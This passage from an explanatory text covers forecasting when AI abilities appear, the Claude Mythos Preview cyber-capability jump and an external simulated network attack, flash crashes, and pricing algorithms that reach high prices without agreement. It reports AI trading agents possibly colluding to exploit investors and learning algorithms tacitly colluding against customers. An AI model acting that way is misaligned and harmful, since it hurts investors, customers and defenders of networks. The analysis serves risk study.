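Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing the model to someone packing a bag of limited size. The model reduces its average loss most by using its capacity where each unit brings the largest reduction. Suppose that loss on web text is A/M^α + C, where M is capacity and A, C and α are positive constants. One more unit of capacity then reduces that loss by αA/M^(α+1), which shrinks as the model grows. The benefit of memorising a fact depends on how often the fact appears and does not shrink as the model grows. A small model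 reduces its loss more by improving on web text in general, so it stores none of the biographies. Once the model is large enough, extra capacity reduces loss more when used for biographies, and the model starts to store them.

The minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact is therefore proportional to 1/M^(α+1). If α were 0.3, for example, a model with ten times the capacity could learn facts that are about 20 times rarer. Gu and colleagues confirmed the form of this relationship for the invented biographies and for real facts from Wikipedia. The transitions also appeared in loss on held-out text, so exact-match scoring did not create them. A similar threshold appeared for a simple calculation, finding the slope of a line between two points.

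Most of these models were tiny by current standards, and recalling an invented birthplace is a modest ability. The result still matters for the definition because it separates abruptness from unpredictability, which Wei and colleagues had joined. The change is abrupt, and small models show almost no sign of it, but someone who knows the power law can predict roughly where it will happen.

Schaeffer and colleagues mention a hypothesis by Michaud and colleagues that predicting text consists of a great many separate small skills, and that larger networks have room for more of them. If each skill has its own threshold, loss can fall smoothly as a model grows even though each skill appears suddenly.

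Averages over many models are likely to hide thresholds for a similar reason. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang analysed two snapshots of a public leaderboard, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. This is evidence against a single size at which abilities suddenly appear in all models. But the models differed in design, data and later training, so their individual thresholds would have fallen at different sizes, making the average change gradually.

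Krakauer and colleagues require evidence from inside the network before they call an ability emergent, and such evidence now exists for a few abilities. Yang and colleagues, whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, studied how models complete an abstract pattern such as ABA with words they have not seen in that pattern. They found the same three stages in models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters: one group of components turns words into abstract variables, a second works out the next variable in the pattern, and a third turns that variable back into a word. Four versions of GPT-2, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, lacked reliable components for the first stage and did badly on the task. GPT-2 is also older and was trained on less text, so size may not be the only reason.

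### What developers can forecast

Developers can predict average loss well, at least while they keep to one training recipe. Predicting a score on an existing benchmark is harder, but often possible if they first use a continuous measure, or ask enough questions to detect a success rate of one in a thousand. They can then work out how accuracy on whole answers will change as the model grows. If they know how often a type of fact appears in the training text, they can use the power law found by Gu and colleagues to estimate roughly how large a model must be to learn it.

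Sorting questions by difficulty can also help predict sudden jumps. Wu and Lo, whose method Berti and colleagues review, found that as models grow, scores on hard questions often fall and then recover, while scores on easy questions rise, dip and rise again. These changes can cancel out, so the overall score looks flat until both groups improve together. Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to easy and hard questions, which predicted the jump better than a single S-shaped curve did. They tested the method mostly on multiple-choice questions, and it needs past results on a benchmark to sort the questions by difficulty.

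All these methods start with a task that someone has chosen to measure. Developers often use small trial models to decide what text to include in training, but Gu and colleagues add that these models can show little or nothing about what a larger one will learn from specialised text. If a large model is close to a threshold of the kind Zhao and colleagues describe, the best available forecast is a probability, and the developer will usually train the model only once.

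### A jump between releases: Claude Mythos Preview

A scaling curve compares models that differ in size but are otherwise built in much the same way. Two successive releases can also differ in training text, training methods and the time they spend on each problem, so a capability jump between them does not show that scale caused the gain or that a threshold lay between the two models.

A well-documented example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Its *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes a striking leap over the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Because of the model's skill in computer security, Anthropic gave access only to a limited group of organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair weaknesses first.

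To compare the leap with earlier progress, Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks into one index. In the period leading up to Mythos Preview, the index rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on when that period is taken to start. The range is wide partly because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the new model precisely. Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to advances by its human researchers but withholds the details, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the leap came from scale.

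The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested the model from outside the company in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level security exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It finished the whole simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished it.

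As with arithmetic, the same attempts give different impressions depending on how they are scored. The new model completed about 38% more steps than the old one, and it was also the first model to complete the whole simulation. Both descriptions are accurate, but anyone worried about a real attack has good reason to care about whether a model can finish.

The simulation was easier to attack than many real targets because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network, but that it cannot determine from this test whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Scores were also still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so measured ability depends partly on how many tokens the tester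 allows.

Anthropic apparently did not set out to make Claude Mythos Preview good at security. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks and that the skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. In Anthropic's own account of its tests, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also describe it as a general-purpose model that happens to be strikingly good at security.

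That makes the skill unplanned, but not quite an emergent ability in Wei and colleagues' sense, because it was already present in Opus 4.6, which could complete half of the simulation. Nor is it very mysterious that a model trained to understand and write software became better at finding mistakes in it. Still, a developer who watched only for training on security tasks would have had no warning.

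Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It distinguished finding weaknesses in software from developing working exploits for known weaknesses. For exploit development, it combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

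The evidence was less clear for finding weaknesses. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations exceeded their 2025 level by 142% in April and by 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding vulnerabilities was mainly that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

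The choice of test can hide a jump in capability as well as create one. The gap between Mythos Preview and its rival GPT-5.5 was hard to see at first because both models scored near the maximum on several older benchmarks. Some of the first comparisons also used an early version of Mythos Preview that was very close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was clearly stronger at developing exploits, and GPT-5.5 had still not matched it when Epoch AI published its review.

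Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, two months after announcing Mythos Preview. The newer model completed 36.7% of the attack scenarios in a benchmark called CyScenarioBench, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Epoch AI calls the improvement over Mythos Preview modest.

Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the earlier trend in April 2026. If so, the trend would have reached the same level around November 2026 without a jump, though the 90% interval runs from July 2026 to May 2027. The jump gave people about half a year less to prepare.

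### Why a smooth trend can still surprise people

The trend in a model's average performance is a poor guide to its performance on any one task. Ganguli and colleagues compare the problem to weather, which is harder to predict for a given day than for a season. A single task, such as three-digit addition or breaking into one kind of network, is a tiny part of what a model could be asked to do, so its success rate can change quickly without visibly moving the average. People who have to prepare for such changes usually care about one task rather than the average.

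Tasks with many steps make this worse. The task in the institute's simulation has 32 steps. If we assume for simplicity that the steps are equally hard and independent, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 3% of its attempts. At 95% it finishes 19%, and at 99% it finishes 72%. Someone tracking the reliability of single steps would see slow progress near the top of the scale, while the model went from rarely finishing the whole task to usually finishing it.

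An attacker who can try repeatedly does not need a high success rate. If a model completes each step of a 32-step task 90% of the time, ten attempts give a nearly 30% chance of at least one full success. At 95% per step, the chance is 88%. A safety tester who reports an average over a few attempts may therefore describe a task as mostly out of reach when a persistent user could already complete it. The date of the first success matters more to a defender than the date when the average becomes fairly high, and it comes earlier.

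Model releases can also make steady progress look sudden, because a developer may see gradual improvement over months of training while everyone else sees only the old model and then the new one. Even with a good forecast of when an ability will appear on average, the random variation found by Zhao and colleagues could make one company's model succeed while a similar model elsewhere fails. Forecasters also can't extrapolate performance on a task that nobody has thought to test, and Ganguli and colleagues note that some abilities stay unknown until a user happens to supply an input that brings them out.

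The time an organisation needs to prepare does not shorten when a model improves. Epoch AI expects that if abilities like those of Mythos Preview became widely available, organisations would have to repair vulnerabilities much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. An organisation that needs a year to replace old software needs a year's warning, but at that point the success rate on the whole task may still be too close to zero for an ordinary test to detect.

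## How interacting trading programs produce flash crashes

Programs with ordinary abilities can produce surprising results when they interact. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book about genetics, and found two sellers each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy. A used copy cost $35, according to Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon*.

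Eisen followed the prices for a week and described the pattern in a blog post that Adweek quotes. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

Neither rule is strange. Profnath was undercutting a competitor by a fraction of a percent. Bordeebook may not have owned the book at all, and a seller who plans to buy a rival's copy when an order comes in has to charge more than the rival does. If the other seller had kept its price at $100, either program would have set a price close to that and left it there. But each program took the other's output as its input, so every round multiplied the price by

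0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

A price that starts at $100 therefore grows like this:

| Rounds | Bordeebook's price |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100 |
| 10 | about $1,080 |
| 20 | about $11,600 |
| 30 | about $125,000 |
| 40 | about $1.35 million |
| 52 | about $23.4 million |

Going from $100 to the highest price takes about 52 rounds, since ln(23,698,655.93 ÷ 100) ÷ ln(1.268) ≈ 52.1. At one round a day, that is less than eight weeks.

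*Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Kent Anderson, 2011) reports that the price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Profnath then cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook's price followed to $134.97, again 1.270589 times as much. Five days later the price was back up to $237.19, so profnath had apparently corrected the price without changing the rule that set it.

Prices rise if the product of the two multipliers is above 1 and fall if it is below 1, much as a small majority grows or shrinks depending on whether β is above 1. If bordeebook had used 1.001, the product would have been slightly below 1 and both prices would have drifted down. Neither seller could have found the product by testing only its own program. The price rise is an example of population-level emergence with just two agents, although anyone who knew both rules could have predicted it by multiplying the two numbers.

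The spiral did little harm because nobody had to buy the book. In a financial market, programs trade at prices produced by other programs, and those trades move the prices again.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

A *flash crash* is a steep fall in prices within minutes that mostly reverses soon afterwards, with no news to explain it. In the best-known case, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered almost all of them in the next fifteen.

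The crash began in the market for the *E-mini*, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. It trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, and one contract was then worth about $55,000. Offers to buy and sell stay in a list called the *order book* until somebody accepts them. A market is *liquid* if it has enough offers near the current price that even a large sale moves the price only a little.

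Staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), jointly wrote the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). Prices had been unusually volatile that day and liquidity was thinning. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started an automated sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale was taking.

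The rule treats high volume as a sign that many buyers are available. On an average day earlier that week, about 5,900 contracts traded each minute. At that pace, the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and finished in two hours and twenty minutes. On 6 May it sold about 35,000 in the first thirteen minutes. The same company had made a sale of this size before, using manual orders and programs that accounted for price and time, and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

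The first buyers included *high-frequency traders*, firms whose programs trade very often and hold what they buy only briefly, and arbitrageurs, who buy something where it is cheap and sell its equivalent where it is more expensive. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold shares, or units of SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. This spread the selling pressure from Chicago to the stock market.

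High-frequency traders could not hold large positions for long. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) identified the 16 busiest high-frequency trading accounts and found that together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. When these traders reached their limits, they started to sell, often to each other. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading in the E-mini, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200 contracts.

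This passing back and forth mattered because it counted as volume. Under the 9% rule, 27,000 contracts of trading required the program to sell about 2,400 more, although the fast traders had absorbed only 200. As a simplification, suppose that each contract the program sells changes hands k times before someone keeps it. Selling s contracts then creates ks contracts of volume, which lead the program to sell another 0.09ks in the next minute. If k is 5, the program ends up selling almost twice as much as it would have in response to the rest of the market's volume alone. If k is above 11, each round of selling is larger than the last, as in the bookshop, until the program runs out of contracts to sell. Nobody has measured k for that afternoon, so this calculation shows only that the program could speed up its own selling under the rule.

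Meanwhile, buyers were leaving, and by 2:45:28 the order book held offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. With so few left, a small sale could move the price a long way. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange, described how several traders sold 1,100 contracts in about half a second and the price dropped 12.75 points, more than 1%.

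That drop triggered an automatic safeguard, which stopped all trades in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and then began to rise, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the fall. The selling program kept running until about 2:51 and sold more than half of its contracts after the price began to rise.

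Individual shares had no such pause, and some of the strangest prices came after the E-mini had started to recover. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 at 2:50. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share. Some firms kept placeholder offers in the order book at prices they never expected anyone to accept. Once the ordinary offers had gone, programs instructed to trade at any price reached these placeholders. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40.

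### One seller, one spoofer or the whole market

The sale's share of trading, which its own rule set at about 9%, is a poor measure of its effect because so much of the trading consisted of the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. Kirilenko and colleagues separated out the traders who were building up or running down a position for the day. During the fall, the sellers among them sold about 34,000 more contracts than the buyers bought, and the program had sold about 35,000 by then. Without the program, these longer-term traders' purchases and sales would have roughly balanced, which is good evidence that the crash would not have happened then without the sale.

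It was still not enough on its own to cause a crash. The company's earlier sale caused none, and on 6 May the same program, following the same rule, also sold tens of thousands of contracts into a rising market. The difference was in how the other traders responded.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined that response using records of every E-mini trade by more than 15,000 accounts from 3 to 6 May. On ordinary days, the high-frequency traders were quick to take the last offers at a price just before it changed. They made 34% of purchases in which the buyer accepted a waiting offer, but 58% of the last 100 contracts bought this way before the price rose. They traded in much the same way on 6 May. The second-by-second relationship between their holdings and the price did not change significantly while the market fell, although it did for a slower group that the study calls market makers.

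This is close to the comparison needed to test for population-level emergence. Fast traders who looked harmless from Monday to Wednesday followed the same pattern on Thursday, but the market around them had changed. However, finding no statistically significant change in their trading does not prove that there was none, and the data include only completed trades, so they do not show who cancelled offers to buy. The fast traders may still have done damage by following the same pattern, since shortly before the pause they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, while the price fell further.

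Another explanation is that arbitrage between markets broke down. About a dozen exchanges traded the same American shares in 2010, and arbitrageurs kept their prices together. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) argues that when this arbitrage failed, a seller in one market was left with only the buyers there. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen explains that prices on different exchanges drifted apart before the crash and that the first shares to show this were also the first to crash. At the worst point, a trader could have bought the E-mini for over 1% less than SPY was selling for, a gap that arbitrageurs would normally close almost at once.

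On this account, the large seller was also harmed. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that trading in a cut-off market cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million. They call their evidence suggestive, and the order of events does not establish causation, because arbitrageurs may have withdrawn when they expected trouble. If Menkveld and Yueshen are right, the crash depended on interaction even more than the official account implies, since the failure was in the connections between traders.

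The case for a single culprit came five years later, when the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London, with *spoofing*, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders. His program placed four to six very large offers to sell, at least three or four price levels above the best offer, and moved them whenever the price moved, so that other traders could see them but hardly ever accept them. He admitted the charges in a settlement described in the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). On 6 May his program changed its orders more than 81,000 times but sold only 81 contracts. At times his orders made up 20–29% of all the offers to sell.

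Other facts in the CFTC's case make it less likely that he caused the crash alone. He cancelled the orders at 2:40, about a minute before the steepest part of the fall. He also used the program on more than 400 trading days, and the market did not collapse on the other days. The CFTC claimed only that he contributed to an imbalance between sell and buy orders, which contributed to the loss of liquidity.

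In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) reconstructed the order book to the millisecond and tested whether an excess of sell offers far from the current price predicts later price changes. They found little or no relationship and concluded that Sarao was highly unlikely to have caused the crash. Their data fitted the official explanation that a large sale in an already unsettled market caused it. In their simulation, the chance of a flash crash depended on the ratio of high-frequency traders who accept existing offers to slower traders who buy and sell for longer-term reasons.

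They could not completely rule out that his orders contributed. Some programs may have read offers far from the market price as a signal, and slower traders may have left the market as a result. Nobody can now test this, because analysts do not have the code of the programs that were running that day and cannot rerun the afternoon without his orders. Even then, his orders could have moved the price only if other traders responded to them, because the orders almost never led to a trade.

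It is also uncertain why the crash ended. Most accounts credit the five-second pause. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of SPY trades started arriving late at about the time the crash began, and that the delay kept growing. When it reached 90 seconds, the system started to label the reports as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. The delay may have caused traders to withdraw because they no longer trusted the prices they saw, or it may have been only a result of heavy trading. Aldrich and colleagues call this finding preliminary.

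The dispute is mostly about what triggered the crash, and a single trader can trigger a crash that takes many traders to produce. The fall on 6 May needed a seller that ignored price, fast traders with small position limits, arbitrageurs who spread the selling pressure, and buyers who left. Aldrich and colleagues compare the market to a system near a critical point, where any of millions of actions might have started the slide. Knight Capital's loss in 2012, by contrast, came from one firm's faulty software.

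Later flash crashes support this view. US government bonds had one in October 2014, and the pound had one on 7 October 2016, well over a year after police arrested Sarao. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether the level of risk would have stayed much the same if one person had acted differently. By that test, flash crashes are a structural risk, even if the 2010 crash would not have happened without that particular sale.

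### Trading by learning systems and language models

The selling program of 2010 followed a rule simple enough to state in one sentence. A system that learns to trade by trial and error can arrive at a strategy that nobody wrote down, and a language-model agent can read the news and decide how to respond. Financial authorities issued several warnings about such agents in 2026, most of them about similarity or coordination among them.

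Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that autonomous trading agents could make markets more volatile if they reacted in unison, and that new regulation might be needed (Constantin, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised the case of traders who all use the same few models trained on overlapping data. He also expects agents to be able to move deposits out of a bank faster than the bank can respond (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs as ECB Flags Market*, 2026).

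The worry about similarity is that trading could become a *monoculture*, a state in which many users rely on the same model or similar ones, so that their errors coincide. Some arithmetic shows why even a little similarity matters. Suppose that n traders each buy or sell s contracts, with buying and selling equally likely, and that the correlation between any two of them is ρ. The typical gap between total buying and total selling is then

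s√(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

If 1,000 traders each trade 100 contracts and decide independently, the gap is about 3,200 contracts. If the correlation between their decisions, ρ, is only 0.1, the gap is about 31,800. In May 2010 the fast traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could have absorbed the first gap but not the second. The second is nearly as large as the gap they faced that day.

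Population-level emergence starts when the first sales lower the price and other agents sell because it has fallen. Traders that sell at the same time only because they are similar don't show emergence, since each would have sold without the others. A monoculture makes emergence more likely because its first sales lower the price more, and it can also leave fewer traders willing to buy at the lower price.

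Coordination is a separate worry. Jonathan Hall, a Bank of England committee member, warned in November that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) describes research by Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein on one way this could happen. Some investors buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. Well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to exploit them, for example by pushing a price up, waiting for these investors to follow and then selling to them. Agents would need to plan several steps ahead to do this, so more capable individual agents could make the market more fragile.

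Some warnings that AI threatens financial stability concern risks other than trading agents. In August the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, and supervisors in the United States and Canada named AI as a threat. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) lists the reasons as stretched share valuations, rising borrowing by small investors and weaknesses in cybersecurity. All three could cause a crisis even if people made every trade.

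These statements describe what could happen, and the measured effects are more modest. The International Monetary Fund reported in October 2024 that exchange-traded funds run with AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while most other actively managed share funds took more than a year. This shows that the funds run with AI trade more often, but not that they sell at the same time or make prices less stable.

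One experiment is some evidence against these warnings. In 2025 the Federal Reserve economists Anne Hansen and Seung Jung Lee had language models play an investment game from earlier research on herding, in which people ignore their own information and follow the crowd. The models relied mostly on their own information and herded less than people had. Explicit instructions to maximise profit could lead them to follow others when that was the profitable choice.

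This result is compatible with the finding of De Marzo and colleagues that language models copy majorities. In their experiment neither option was better and the agents had nothing else to go on, whereas the investment game gave each player a private clue about the right answer. Real traders who run the same model on the same news would have few private clues. The game is therefore good evidence against the fear that language models naturally follow crowds, but it is little help in judging Barr's case, in which agents reach the same decision without looking at each other.

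Trading records could help test that case, but only if they identify the model behind each account. Kirilenko and colleagues knew which account made each E-mini trade but still had to infer each trader's type from its buying and selling patterns. Two accounts at unrelated firms may run the same model, and they would look independent in trading records until they sold at the same time.

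## How pricing algorithms come to charge high prices without an agreement

The two booksellers' programs raised a price far beyond what any customer would pay, so neither seller gained. Programs that learn from their profits can settle on a high price that people still pay, which benefits the sellers and hurts customers. Many sellers already leave pricing to software. Over a third of the vendors of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had automated their prices by 2015, according to a study cited in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020).

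A *supracompetitive price* is higher than the price competing firms would charge if each maximised its own current profit. Firms can reach such prices by making an agreement, which competition law usually forbids. They can also reach them by *tacit coordination*, which means behaving in ways that benefit the group as an agreement would, without making one. Economists usually call this tacit collusion.

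Much of the research uses one simulated market. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and each customer buys from one of them or from neither. If firm A charges a and firm B charges b, the share of customers who buy from A is

e^((2 − a)/0.25) / [e^((2 − a)/0.25) + e^((2 − b)/0.25) + 1]

With 100 customers, the formula gives these results:

| A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit | Customers who buy nothing |
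|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22 | 22 | 6 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 34 | 34 | 27 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41 | 20 | 16 |

The competitive price is 1.47, because when both firms charge it, neither can earn more by changing its own price alone. A single company that owned both firms would charge 1.92, the monopoly price. Two separate firms would also both prefer 1.92 to 1.47, but if both charged 1.92, either could earn 7 more in the next period by cutting its price to 1.66. The textbook explanation is that firms resist this temptation because they fear a price war. If firm A cut its price and firm B responded by charging the competitive price for good, A would gain 7 once and then earn 12 less in every later period.

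### Two programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues tested whether simple learning programs would learn to charge high prices in this market. The programs used *Q-learning*, a method in which a program keeps a table of estimates and improves them by trial and error. The table has a row for each situation and a column for each action. Each cell holds an estimate of the current and future profit from taking that action in that situation.

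The situation was the pair of prices from the period before. Each program could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price, so its table had 225 rows, 15 columns and 3,375 estimates. After each period it updated the one cell it had just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the new row)

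The learning rate α was 0.15 in the main experiment. The discount factor δ was 0.95, so a profit in the next period was worth 95% of the same profit now. With these values, a cell that held 600 would rise to about 603 if the program earned 33 and the best estimate in its new row was 620.

A program that always chose the price with the highest estimate would never test its estimates for the other prices. The programs therefore *explored*, meaning they sometimes chose a price at random. Every choice was random at the start. In the main experiment, the chance of a random choice fell to about 2% after a million periods and continued towards zero. The programs started with no information about demand, could not send messages, and had no instruction to cooperate.

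Calvano and colleagues ran each pair of programs until neither one's preferred choices had changed for 100,000 periods in a row. With mid-range settings, this took 850,000 periods on average. If the programs changed their prices every five minutes, this would take about eight years.

To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues used the *profit gain*:

(observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

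If firms would earn 100 each under competition and 150 under a monopoly, and they actually earn 140, the profit gain is 40/50, or 0.8. A value of 0 means full competition, and 1 means the firms earn monopoly profits.

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, with 1,000 pairs of programs for each. The average profit gain was between 0.7 and 0.9 for every combination. Prices were usually below the monopoly level, but profits were still high because profit changes little near its peak. For example, if both firms charge 1.78, the price is about two thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, but the profit gain is about 0.87.

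Adding competitors made high prices harder to sustain, though by less than one might expect. The profit gain fell from 0.85 with two firms to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. It also fell below 0.6 when a firm entered and left the market at random.

### What happens after a forced price cut

High prices alone do not convince most economists that firms are coordinating, because the firms may just be bad at maximising profit. Calvano and colleagues therefore looked for a reward-punishment scheme, in which firms keep prices high because each expects the other to retaliate if it cuts its price. After training the pricing programs, they forced one to undercut its rival for a single period, then let both choose freely again.

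After one program was forced to cut its price, the rival cut its price too in the next period. In pairs that had settled at 1.78, the rival's price fell to about 1.54 on average, regardless of the size of the forced cut. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that undercut earned less profit than if it had kept its price.

Other results also seemed to support the punishment explanation. After a small forced price cut, both programs went even lower in the next period, which Calvano and colleagues thought hard to explain if prices were only drifting back to a resting point. When they made the programs short-sighted by lowering δ to 0.35, the profit gain dropped to 0.16. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish anyone, also ended close to the competitive level. The programs could evidently learn to compete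 when competing was the only sensible strategy.

### Coordination or a failure to learn

Economists have disputed this interpretation ever since. One alternative is that the programs keep prices high because their estimates of what each price earns are out of date. Suppose that two programs without memory choose between 1.66 and 1.92. They earn 29 each if both charge 1.66 and 34 each if both charge 1.92. A program that has mostly tried 1.66 while its rival was also charging 1.66 will estimate that 1.66 earns 29. It therefore stays at 1.92, even though switching to 1.66 would earn it 41 while its rival charges 1.92. If the rival has made the same mistake, both prices stay high without any threat of retaliation.

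*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reviews several studies that support this explanation. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had short-sighted programs work out after each period what every price would have earned, and update their estimates for all of them. Prices fell to the competitive level. In the example above, such a program would account for the missed 41 and undercut its rival. Hansen, Misra and Pai got prices above the competitive level from algorithms that had no way to punish a rival.

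Even simpler software can have a similar problem. Many pricing systems estimate how customers respond to price and then choose the price they estimate to be most profitable. In the simulated market, a firm that raises its price from 1.47 to 1.57 alone drops from 47 customers to 37, but it keeps 46 if its rival makes the same increase at the same time. A program that leaves out the rival's price would estimate from the second case that customers hardly respond to price, and it would charge more. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that firms' prices can start to move together even when each firm experiments independently.

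Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues answered Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in a later paper, *Algorithmic Collusion*. They argue that the difference lies in how the programs explore. A program can explore mechanically if its table starts with estimates that are far too high, because every price it tries then earns less than estimated and it moves on to another. Calvano and colleagues accept that high prices can be spurious, but maintain that programs that explore at random learn real coordination.

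The amount of exploration also affects prices, but not always in the same direction. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports research in which Q-learning programs with enough random exploration did not reach high prices. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning firms can lock in prices above the competitive level forever, and that the lower bound on the probability of this rises as exploration falls. Calvano and colleagues, however, found the largest profit gains when exploration was extensive and faded slowly, up to a point. Extra early exploration may help two programs find a high price together, while exploration that never stops keeps disrupting that price.

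If more exploration prevents high prices, it matters whether firms would choose it. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2023) studies a game in which two firms first choose how much their Q-learning programs will explore. He proves that both firms earn more than the competitive profit in every equilibrium. In his simulations, firms tended to explore more than was good for their joint profit, so competition over the settings removed only part of their gain over the competitive profit. This is a good reply to the claim that high prices come only from a researcher's choice of settings.

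### Programs that have only met each other

The programs in each pair trained together in the main experiment, but a firm could not normally train its software against its competitor's actual program. Calvano and colleagues therefore paired each trained program with one it had not trained with. The profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.2. As the programs kept learning, profits recovered to somewhat below the original level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

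The 2025 survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* cites a study in which coordination also broke down when programs moved from their training environment to the market. The survey reports little evidence that firms use Q-learning much for pricing.

The most thorough check of the punishment explanation is by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (October 2026). They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, stopped all learning, and repeated the forced price cut. Their results matched the original. Prices settled about two thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The rival responded to the cut by lowering its own price in 1,013 pairs, and both programs returned to their old prices, or to the same repeating cycle of prices, in 98% of pairs.

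Then they forced one program to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the rival responded by cutting its own price, on average from 1.78 to about 1.51, and prices climbed back as before. Epivent and Lambin had already found that price rises set off the same price wars as cuts. A firm trying to deter undercutting would have no obvious reason to retaliate when its competitor raised its price.

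The return to high prices was also weak evidence of a strategy. When two algorithms have fixed tables, their current prices determine their next prices. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of algorithms, all 225 possible starting combinations of prices led to the same long-run prices, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. Even pairs of tables filled with random numbers returned to their old prices in 70% of trials, though more slowly.

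Calvano and colleagues mapped the behaviour of one pair of algorithms in detail and found that prices first fell and then climbed whenever they started away from the level where the pair had settled. If that is typical, prices would fall further after a small cut whether or not either algorithm was punishing it, so the further fall is weaker evidence of punishment.

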